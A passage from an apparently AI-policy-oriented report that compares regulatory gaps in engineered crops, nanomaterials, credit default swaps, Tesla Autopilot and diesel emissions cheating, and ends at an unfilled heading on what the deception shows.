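The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), has regulated genetically engineered plants since 1987 as possible plant pests, a category meant for things like insects, fungi and bacteria that damage plants. The category fitted because engineers in the early decades typically used genetic material from plant pests, as Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains. They often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells, and replaced the harmful genes with ones they wanted. APHIS could review nearly all engineered plants as long as nearly all of them contained some pest DNA.

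Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn and garden company, developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. The resistance gene came from thale cress, a small flowering plant, according to ISAAA's *Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011), and Scotts used no material from plant pests. In July 2011 APHIS (2011) announced that it did not consider the grass regulated. The following year, Scotts planned another bluegrass and told the agency that it had used biolistics, which shoots DNA into cells on tiny particles. It said the genes came from plants but kept the genes' identities confidential.

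The worry about a glyphosate-resistant grass is that it will spread and be hard to kill, and the source of the gene affects neither. APHIS had a separate power over noxious weeds, and campaign groups had petitioned it in 2002 to use that power on engineered bluegrass. It refused the same day it announced the other decision. Grist's *Going rogue USDA may have just opened the GMO floodgates* (2011), a critical account, reported that the USDA accepted that the grass could meet its standard for a noxious weed. But the department considered engineered and ordinary bluegrass basically the same, and it did not treat ordinary bluegrass as a noxious weed. This is the argument from resemblance again, and it leaves out glyphosate resistance, the one feature Scotts had changed.

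Another Scotts grass shows how much regulation depended on the DNA's source. The company's creeping bentgrass also resists glyphosate, but APHIS regulated it because it contains sequences from plant pests. To have it deregulated, Scotts and its partner Monsanto had to petition APHIS, arguing that the grass posed no plant pest risk. APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* sets out how the agency's decision then had to comply with environmental law.

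Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warned that a plant with no potential to be a pest "can escape regulation entirely" (The Hagstrom Report, *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*). The group later noted that Scotts employees were going to plant the grass at home, whereas companies had previously grown unapproved crops only in controlled plots (Union of Concerned Scientists, *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through*). The USDA had encouraged Scotts to develop stewardship measures (Farm and Dairy, *USDA responds to regulation requests regarding Kentucky bluegrass*), but the company did not have to.

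APHIS replaced its rules in 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals. It based the new rules on a plant's trait and how the trait worked, so a plant without pest DNA could need a review. The rules also exempted plants whose changes conventional breeding could have produced. But APHIS still assessed only plant pest risk and left its authority over noxious weeds out of the rules.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rule. It found that APHIS had acted arbitrarily both in leaving its noxious-weed power out of the rule and in adopting the breeding exemptions, according to National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs*. The farm and environmental groups that sued wanted stricter oversight. The ruling removed the exemptions but also restored the rules that had let the bluegrass through.

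Approvals from before the ruling remain valid. In January 2025, APHIS resumed permits and its "Am I Regulated" process, in which developers ask whether the rules cover their plants, and it resumed petitions on 3 March (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). These processes use the 2019 text of the rules (JD Supra, *APHIS Restarts Permitting and “Am I Regulated” Processes for Products of Biotechnology*). A plant made without pest DNA can therefore apparently go unregulated again, however weedy it might become.

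### How much damage followed

Even a long gap in oversight does little harm if the product is fairly safe or if something else keeps the risk down, such as another agency's rules or the maker's own caution. A gap can also look harmless because nobody is required to check for harm.

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the National Academies reviewed almost 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. However, they considered weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate a major agricultural problem.

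This is good evidence that engineering a plant does not in itself make it dangerous to eat. It is weaker evidence about plants that escape review, because most of the research concerned maize, soybean and cotton, and APHIS had reviewed the main varieties. The resistant weeds also arose around crops that the trigger had brought under review. APHIS had assessed whether those crops were plant pests, and a crop can pass that test even if farmers' heavy use of one weedkiller breeds resistant weeds.

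The clearest case of an escape also involves a regulated plant, Scotts's creeping bentgrass. It spread from a test plot in Oregon and was still causing problems for homeowners miles away in 2011, according to Grist. The unregulated bluegrass has no comparable record of damage, but no one was required to keep such a record.

Nanomaterials have shown more signs of hazard than proven cases of illness. TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. EDF's *Shining a (partly shaded) light on nanomaterials that present "substantial risk"* (2008) found eight such notices about nanomaterials in the EPA's postings from 2004 to 2008. The lack of proven harm is less reassuring for nanomaterials than for crops, because the reporting rule never required companies to run tests or follow their workers' health.

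| Product | Exposure period | Months | First warning | Warned months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale forms of listed chemicals | July 2004 or earlier to 14 August 2017 | at least 156 | British scientific study, 29 July 2004 | 156 |
| Engineered plants without pest DNA | 7 July 2011 to at least 3 March 2025 | at least 164 | Petition on engineered bluegrass, 2002 | at least 164 |

Companies were making nanoparticles before anyone had settled how the law applied to them, so the first count can only start at the warning, which came from a study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Kalaugher (2004) reported in *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* that Ann Dowling, who chaired the study, said nanoparticle production "does not trigger additional testing". She was describing British conditions. Counting instead from Environmental Defense's May 2006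 letter about TSCA gives 135 months. The count ends with the 2017 rule because it made reporting compulsory, but under a stricter standard that requires someone to assess the risk, the gap is still open.

The count for plants starts with the bluegrass decision, which came nine years after the petition, so the whole count falls after a warning. Excluding the time when the 2020 rule was in force would shorten the count by roughly four years, but APHIS was not assessing weed risk under that rule either.

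Both triggers made sense when officials adopted them. A chemical's molecules are a good guide to its dangers, and a trigger based on every change in particle size would overwhelm the EPA with notices. As the technology changed, officials needed to ask whether each trigger still tracked the hazard or only something that used to accompany it. Comparing pairs of products is one way to find out. Scotts's two grasses shared the trait that caused concern, but APHIS regulated only one of them. Fine and coarse titanium dioxide pose different risks to workers, but TSCA's inventory lists them as the same substance.

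## Risks that fall between two regulators

Scotts's bluegrass escaped review because nothing in it triggered the plant pest rules. A gap can also open when a product triggers several sets of rules at once. Each agency examines the part in its own field, but the danger comes from how the parts interact. Officials can then do their jobs properly while reasonably assuming that someone else is handling the rest. This happened with credit default swaps, the contracts that helped bring the insurance group AIG close to collapse in 2008, and with cars that do part of the driving.

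### How a credit default swap works

A credit default swap is a private contract about somebody else's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to pay the debt's face value if the borrower defaults. Suppose a bank owns a $10 million bond and pays 2 per cent a year, or $200,000, for protection. If the company that issued the bond goes bankrupt after three years, the bank has paid $600,000 in fees. It hands the bond to the seller and receives $10 million. If the bond is still worth $4 million, the seller has lost $5.4 million after counting the fees.

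The buyer of a credit default swap doesn't have to own the bond it covers. Nine hedge funds that expect the company to fail can also buy the same protection, and the seller then collects $2 million a year but stands to lose about $60 million if the company goes bankrupt. Insurance law prevents this by allowing only someone with a stake in a house or a car to insure it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, also noted that regulators make insurers set money aside for claims, but nobody required swap sellers to do so.

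Swaps on corporate debt first appeared in 1994, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010). Banks wanted to keep lending to good customers without carrying all the risk themselves. By 2006, one trade survey put the face value of the debt covered by credit derivatives, most of them swaps of this kind, at just over $20 trillion, while another put it at more than $34 trillion. Face value greatly overstates what anyone could lose, but the $14 trillion gap suggests how little outsiders knew about this market of private, unregulated contracts.

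### Neither insurance, nor a future, nor a security

In June 2000 the New York State Insurance Department told a law firm, in reply to its inquiry, that a credit default swap was not insurance because the seller has to pay whether or not the buyer has lost anything. The blog post *CDS Are Not Insurance Contracts* (2012) quotes the key passage. The English market relied on similar advice, known as the Potts opinion. *Credit Default Swaps and Insurance* (Juurikkala, 2011) disputes that opinion, arguing that many buyers do use swaps to cover a real loss and that a contract can be insurance even if it does more than compensate for a loss.

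Futures are standard contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. American law generally required them to trade on an exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps that banks, large companies and other wealthy parties negotiated privately. To qualify, the parties had to treat each other's creditworthiness as important, and they could not use a clearing house without special permission. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and pays if either one fails. The CFTC set these conditions partly to stop an unregulated exchange from developing, but they also meant that a swap normally qualified only if the buyer bore the risk that the seller would fail.

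The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities such as shares and bonds. A 2000 law declared that swaps were not securities. The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps, but according to CCBJ's *Credit Default Swap Regulation Overview*, the law barred it from taking measures to prevent fraud.

Each of these classifications was defensible. Insurance law protects policyholders, futures law protects open pricing, and securities law protects investors from being misled. But none of them required anyone to check whether one firm had promised more than it could pay.

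Bank supervisors counted a swap as protection. Under the first Basel accord, an international agreement on bank capital, a bank normally needed $8 million of its own funds behind $100 million of corporate loans. With protection from an approved seller, it could need as little as $1.6 million. That is sensible if the seller holds money against the same loans, but if the seller holds nothing, the loans are as risky as before and there is $6.4 million less to absorb losses.

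Gensler (2010) explained in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that contracts of this kind made up more than 70 per cent of AIG's swap portfolio. AIG had sold them mainly to European banks. Many of those banks needed more capital once AIG was in trouble, although these contracts had not started AIG's losses.

### Warnings from 1994 to 2000

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported on derivatives on 18 May 1994. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The next day, the head of the GAO told a House subcommittee that the derivatives affiliates of insurance companies faced limited state regulation and no federal oversight (Bowsher 1994, *Financial Derivatives*). Insurers' derivatives business had doubled in two years, while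 banks' had grown by 41 per cent. Bowsher warned that the sudden failure of a large dealer could end in a taxpayer bailout, and he asked Congress to put the affiliates under a federal regulator at once.

Congressman Edward Markey, whose panel held the hearing, agreed that there was "a regulatory black hole", according to American Banker's *Markey and Dingell Will Draft Derivatives Bill in Wake of GAO Report*. A month later the GAO noted that the proposed legislation still left out the affiliates of insurers and securities firms. Dealers lobbied heavily against the legislation, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan opposed it, and Congress did not pass it.

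On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chairperson Brooksley Born, asked the public whether its 1993 exemption still made sense. The agency's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put dozens of questions to the industry, including whether clearing houses should handle swaps and whether dealers should have to hold capital, but proposed no rule. Although the CFTC wanted to look harder at the market, it suggested that capital rules might be unnecessary, partly because many dealers already had to meet other regulators' standards.

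Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected the same day. They worried that the inquiry would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. This was reasonable, since a future traded off an exchange was illegal unless it had an exemption, and a party that had lost money on a swap might have used that doubt to avoid paying. But Greenspan had his own doubts about the market. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, quoted a remark he had made that day, that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested. And eventually that's going to happen".

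In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion of derivatives by face value, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by the fund's dealers. Neither the dealers nor federal regulators had known how large its positions were. Weeks later, Congress temporarily stopped the CFTC from acting on swaps. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most privately negotiated derivatives outside the authority of both the CFTC and the SEC, though the SEC could still pursue fraud. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal.

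Greenspan had argued that private contracts between professionals needed no separate regulation as long as supervisors oversaw the dealers under banking and securities law. AIG's swap dealer was neither a bank nor a securities firm, and Bowsher had described this gap in supervision in 1994.

### AIG runs out of cash

AIG Financial Products ran the swap business from Connecticut and London. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, and the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which usually oversaw savings banks, supervised the parent company. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the inquiry commission considered that office a weak regulator and found that deregulation had barred the states from regulating the swaps.

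In 2007 AIG was protecting debt with a face value of $527 billion. Selling protection on many unrelated companies spreads the risk, because the companies rarely fail together. AIG had also sold protection on securities built from home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit. A fall in house prices affects all such loans at once, so AIG could lose money on many of these contracts at the same time.

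AIG had put up no collateral when it sold the swaps, but buyers could demand it later, for instance if the rating agencies downgraded the company. The business therefore needed almost no cash in good years but might suddenly need tens of billions of dollars in a bad one. An official's August 2008 memo listed the downgrade clauses among AIG's main weaknesses, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies downgraded AIG in mid-September, and it could not raise the money. According to Gensler, taxpayers had to put in $180 billion, and $60 billion of the first $90 billion went straight through AIG to other financial firms.

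New York's insurance department then reversed its position, announcing on 22 September that it would regulate certain swaps as insurance from January. Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008) explained that the plan covered only swaps whose buyer had a material interest in the underlying debt. A firm that sold the same contract to a speculator would not have been covered, although it would have owed just as much after a default. The plan also raises some doubt about how completely the 2000 Act had excluded state regulation, but the department never tested this. In November it shelved the plan because federal officials were making progress on their own rules, according to Mondaq (2008).

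### How much of the crisis was due to swaps

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that privately negotiated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act a turning point. In its account, swaps increased demand for mortgage securities by making them look safe. They also let investors place several bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which other firms would fail if AIG did.

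Other commissioners disagreed. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey and colleagues (2011) rejected any single cause, whether derivatives, housing policy or greed. Peter Wallison, who blamed decades of government efforts to promote home ownership, wrote that the commission had searched diligently but never found evidence that swaps contributed significantly (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). Kohlhagen (2010) told the commission that swaps had played no role in causing the crisis and had even helped to delay it, since AIG sold $80 billion of protection on mortgage-backed bonds between March 2005 and autumn 2006. The Mercatus Center's *Credit Default Swaps and Regulatory Reform* takes the middle view that swaps made the losses worse but were not a fundamental cause.

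The middle view is probably closest to the truth. Swaps did not make lenders give mortgages to people who could not repay them, and AIG was also losing heavily on a separate securities-lending business, so better rules on swaps alone might not have saved it. But Kohlhagen's evidence fits poorly with his conclusion, because if AIG's sales kept the mortgage market going for another year and a half, lenders had that much longer to make bad loans.

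The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, which complicates blaming the division between agencies. Supervisors had noticed before the crash that swaps could concentrate risk, but in the commission's words they "reacted weakly". The same officials might have been just as relaxed under a single regulator. But the split made inaction easy, because no agency had the job of adding up AIG's promises and comparing the total with its cash.

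### What the reform covered

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Gensler, who by then chaired the CFTC, had told the commission that the bill would cover every kind of dealer, including "the next AIG". Dealers would have to hold capital, exchange collateral and keep records. Standardised swaps between financial firms would have to go through a clearing house. Compulsory clearing began on 11 March 2013 with the most active traders and the most common contracts, including swaps on broad indexes of corporate debt.

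Clearing would have done little about AIG's mortgage swaps, because a clearing house has to value each contract daily, and these were custom contracts on securities that hardly anyone traded. The capital and collateral rules for dealers matter more for that kind of business, and they came later. Congress had also divided the market again, giving the CFTC swaps on broad indexes and the SEC swaps on a single borrower or security, which are closer to what AIG was selling. The SEC's capital and collateral rules for non-bank dealers did not apply until October 2021.

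### Cars that do part of the driving

American law divides road safety regulation between vehicles and drivers, a division that was clear enough while only people drove. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars comply, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The states test and license drivers and write the traffic laws.

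In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, much of it as a software update to cars that customers already owned. It was a Level 2 system, meaning it could keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when necessary. No federal standard covered how well the software steered, and states did not test its driving. Tesla had already certified the cars, and the owners already had licences. The new risk came from combining automated driving with human supervision, since people who have little to do tend to stop paying attention.

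On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car was travelling at 74 miles per hour, 9 above the limit, and neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and Brown died. He had kept his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to EHS Today (2017).

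Two federal bodies investigated and reached quite different conclusions. NHTSA looked for a defect in 43,781 Teslas and closed the case in January 2017 without finding one, according to its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The car had worked as Tesla intended. Its emergency brakes had not responded to the truck, but Tesla had designed them to prevent rear-end collisions, not to deal reliably with crossing traffic, as Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors* explained.

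The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, looked at the driver and the car together. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (September 2017) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, caused by his overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

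Tesla meant Autopilot for highways with exit ramps, and this road was not one. Consumer Reports noted the board's finding that GPS-based software could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot there. The board also criticised how the car monitored its driver. The car sensed whether hands were turning the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention because a person can hold the wheel while watching a film. Tesla relied on a human to catch the system's mistakes, much as Boeing relied on pilots.

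### Reports and a recall

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a driving automation system of Level 2 or higher had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Until then, the agency had relied largely on complaints, news stories and whatever companies chose to share. With the order, it could count the reported crashes but could not calculate a crash rate, because companies did not have to report how many miles people drove with the systems on. The NTSB had listed the lack of such data among its concerns four years earlier.

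In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more alerts and checks. The following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

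The recall counts in favour of extending old rules. Congress had not changed NHTSA's power over defects between 2017 and 2023, but the agency's idea of a defect had changed. In 2017 it cleared a system that worked as designed, and by 2023 it was prepared to object to a design that made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention. An agency can apparently close part of a gap by interpreting an old rule more broadly, though in this case it did so only after years of crashes.

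Writing a detailed standard earlier might not have worked much better. Officials who set a test for driver attention in 2015 would very likely have measured hands on the wheel, which the NTSB found in 2017 to be a poor measure of attention. A long approval process could also have delayed features that prevent crashes. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the reporting order, giving companies more time to report and no longer requiring reports of some less serious crashes. The main federal checks were then still crash reports and recalls, which take place after a car is on the road. No federal standard required a manufacturer to show before sale that its system kept drivers attentive.

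### How long the two gaps lasted

| Product | Exposure period | Months | First warning | Warned months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default swaps | 1994 to 11 March 2013 | 218 to 230 | GAO report, 18 May 1994 | 218 to 226 |
| Partly automated cars | 14 October 2015 to 29 June 2021 | 69 | NTSB findings, 12 September 2017 | 46 |

The figure for swaps is a range because the starting date is known only to the year. The GAO warned about derivatives dealers in general, but it identified insurers' affiliates as a weak point and foresaw a bailout, so its warning fits what happened to AIG well. Counting from the CFTC's questions of May 1998 instead gives a warned period of 178 months. Clearing is also a generous end point, because it would have done little about AIG's own contracts. If the count runs to the SEC's rules of October 2021, the exposure period is more than 26 years.

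For cars, as for nanomaterials, the count ends when reporting became compulsory. Ending it at the 2023 recall, which applied to only one manufacturer, would give 98 months of exposure and 75 months of warning. If closing the gap requires a duty to assess the risk before sale, it was still open in June 2025, after 116 months. The start date is also uncertain, because a few other manufacturers had sold simpler systems combining steering and cruise control before Autopilot.

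In both cases, a chart of which agency regulated what would have shown no obvious gaps. AIG had state and federal supervisors, and Brown had a driving licence and a certified car. To find the gap, someone would have had to start with how things could go wrong, such as every buyer demanding collateral in the same week, or a driver and a computer each relying on the other to watch the road, and then establish who was responsible for the whole risk. The same question applies to an AI agent that one company builds and another deploys.

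## Emissions tests that software could recognise

Rules on exhaust emissions were stricter than those on Autopilot, which could be sold without evidence that it kept drivers attentive. Carmakers in the United States and Europe had to pass an emissions test before selling a new model, and officials had clear responsibility for the result. Millions of diesel cars passed the test but exceeded the limit on the road, because the test always followed the same published procedure.

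### Half an hour on rollers

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the procedure. A driver runs the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road, while bags collect the exhaust. EPA regulations set the car's speed at every point in the main test, which lasts 1,874 seconds. The manufacturer submits its own results, and the EPA repeats some of the tests in its laboratory. The old European test was shorter, covering 11 kilometres in 1,180 seconds at an average of 33.6 km/h, according to Transport Policy's *EU: Light-duty*.

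With a fixed test, laboratories can compare their results, manufacturers know what they have to achieve, and no car fails because of a headwind. But regulators care about a car's emissions over thousands of hours on the road, which they can only infer from the half-hour on rollers.

The inference works if an engine responds to a given speed and load in the same way everywhere. That was roughly true when mechanical parts controlled the fuel and air. An engine computer instead changes its settings based on sensor readings such as temperature, speed and gear, so a pass proves only that the settings used during the test were clean. Manufacturers can have good reason to use different settings on the road, because controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog and soot, can increase fuel use or wear out parts.

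American rules allow some adjustments, for instance to protect an engine from damage, if the manufacturer discloses them and they fit one of a few exceptions. Any other device that weakens the emission controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device". The EPA announced in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars that had one. Two years later it caught Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Defeat devices are therefore older than modern engine software, which made them cheaper to add and much harder to see.

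### The truck engines of 1998

On 22 October 1998 the US government settled with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, which together held 95 per cent of the US market. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) alleged that the companies had sold 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. The engines met the limits during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the permitted NOx on the highway. According to DieselNet, an information service on diesel engines, the trucks dated from the previous ten years, and their engine computers switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx.

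The EPA had discovered the problem in 1997 by testing one company's engine. The companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and new testing. They also had to pass additional tests designed to reveal any new defeat devices.

Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported that the manufacturers denied polluting illegally and said the agency had known about the test. The government's complaint against Mack and Renault alleged that they had not adequately disclosed their software strategies to the EPA (Federal Register). Because the companies settled, no trial established who was right. On either account, an engine could pass the test and still pollute heavily on a long motorway journey.

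### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the NOx limit and also make a car that enough Americans would buy. So they wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles. It ran the emission controls fully when it detected a test and cut them back the rest of the time, when the car could emit up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year.

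The cheating came to light through a small study of diesel cars that was not designed to detect it. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how cars built for the stricter American rules compared. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the study, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

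Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel vehicles and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One vehicle emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the models, but WVU Today later identified the two worst as Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

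The team had also arranged for California's regulator to test those two on rollers, where one emitted about half the limit and the other a little over a third. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less. The researchers confined their conclusions to the three vehicles they had tested. Such a small sample could not show how common the problem was, but it did show that a pass in the laboratory did not guarantee low emissions on the road.

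California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. For about 18 months, its employees blamed innocent technical faults. Volkswagen had meanwhile made the software better at recognising tests, partly because engineers suspected that running in test mode was damaging the exhaust system. The new version also monitored the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed it on existing cars as an update and told customers it would improve durability and emissions.

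The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. It first counted about 482,000 cars, according to DW's *Volkswagen accused of evading clean air standards*. In November the agency added cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the American total at about 590,000. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements.

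### Why the truck case did not protect car buyers

The EPA responded to what it learned in 1998, when it also settled defeat-device cases against Ford and Honda. It wrote to manufacturers requiring them to disclose and justify every device that altered the emission controls. This would help if an engineer had misunderstood the rules, but a company that intended to cheat could leave the device out of its application, as Volkswagen did.

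Over the years the agency also expanded its laboratory testing from one driving cycle to five, adding hard acceleration, cold weather and air conditioning. The new cycles gave a better measure of emissions from cars without cheating software. But their scripts were public too, so a dishonest manufacturer could program its software to recognise them as well. Repeating the same tests on older cars would have caught worn-out parts but not software that recognised the tests.

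Regulators adopted a stronger remedy for trucks than for cars. *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method* (Music, 2011) noted that heavy diesel engines sold in the United States also had to undergo testing in real-world use by 2011. The EU had a similar imbalance. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (European Commission, 2016) tightened supervision of emission controls in cars, following principles that already applied to heavy vehicles. Officials had learned that laboratory tests of trucks could be misleading, but they were slow to apply the lesson to cars with the same kind of computer.

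The EPA told its auditors that diesel cars were too small a share of American traffic to merit extraordinary oversight, which was a defensible way to spend a limited budget. Outside experts told the auditors that they had seen no clear red flag and had assumed that the threat of American penalties and a ruined reputation would deter fraud. The truck settlement gave only modest support to that assumption. Its civil penalties came to about $64 per engine, and everything the companies had to spend, including those penalties, came to roughly $770 per engine. Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties in 2017 came to about $7,300 per American car, on top of settlements worth more than $15 billion.

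### Taking the test onto the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. It began using altered driving cycles and portable equipment, without telling manufacturers in advance what the extra tests would be. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

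The problem was broader in Europe, where most diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, whether or not they had illegal software. Cars that met the limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory emitted an average of 700 to 800 on the road, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's fraud from the legal use of loopholes, by which manufacturers followed the letter of the rules but ignored their purpose. L24's *Car emissions* reported that a European Parliament inquiry found that no national authority had searched for defeat devices.

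Since 1 September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as an improved laboratory test. The road test applied to all new cars from September 2019, according to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*. A driver takes the car through ordinary traffic with portable equipment attached to measure its emissions. Since no two trips are alike and the equipment is less precise than a laboratory's, the rules multiply the legal limit by a tolerance called a conformity factor.

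| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor | Permitted NOx on the road, diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor was also a concession to manufacturers, who wanted time to adapt. The European Court of Auditors noted that an earlier proposal would have set the temporary limit at 128 mg/km and cut pollution further.

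Even the lenient version of the road test worked well. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports the centre's road tests of 117 petrol and diesel cars. Most of the diesels approved before the road test existed exceeded their emissions limits, some emitting several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their limits when the centre drove them within the conditions the rules specify.

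Those conditions limit factors such as temperature, altitude and how hard the driver accelerates, so that nobody can make a car fail by driving it unrealistically. The auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise their cars for this range and let emissions rise outside it. *Euro 6d-temp/6d car emissions* (2020), a factsheet from the German campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, offers some evidence of this. It cites three diesels that emitted 189 to 338 mg/km when the Joint Research Centre drove them harder than the rules allow. That is up to four times the laboratory limit, but less than half of what diesels used to emit on average in ordinary driving. A regulator would do well to combine the EU's published conditions, which make the test fairer, with unannounced tests like the EPA's, which are harder to prepare for.

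### Exposure and damage

| Product | Exposure period | Months | First warning | Warned months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel cars with test-recognising software (United States) | 2009 to 25 September 2015 | 69 to 81 | Truck engine settlements, 22 October 1998 | 69 to 81 |
| Diesel cars with high road emissions (EU) | 1 January 2001 or earlier to 1 September 2017 | at least 200 | Joint Research Centre finding, 2011 | 68 to 80 |

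The American count begins with the truck settlements, but it is debatable whether they were a warning about cars. If only evidence about these particular cars counts, the warning came with the West Virginia report of May 2014, and the warned period falls to 16 months. The end date is generous to the EPA, because its letter announced new tests but did not oblige it to run them. In 2018 the agency's auditors were still recommending that it formalise the tests' role.

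The European count begins when the Euro 3 standard became compulsory for newly registered cars, because the Joint Research Centre found excess emissions in cars built to Euro 3, 4 and 5. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that by 2017 the Commission and national governments had known of the discrepancy for more than a decade, which would make the period in which they had warning considerably longer.

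The damage to health is harder to measure. NOx contributes to pollution that can cause asthma attacks, bronchitis and premature death, but no one can trace a death to a particular car. The European Court of Auditors cites an estimate of more than 1,000 premature deaths a day from air pollution. That estimate covers pollution from all sources, including power stations, farms and traffic, so we cannot use it to work out how many people died because cars emitted more than the law allowed.

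If the 482,000 Volkswagens in the first American count emitted 20 times the NOx limit on average and each covered 12,000 miles a year, they produced about 8,500 excess US tons annually. At 40 times the limit, the figure would be about 17,000. The government put the excess from the truck engines at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, so the truck case, though less famous, was probably much the more harmful of the two American cases. Most of the harm from diesel cars must have fallen on Europe, where they were far more common and many makes exceeded the limits.

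### What the deception does and doesn't tell us

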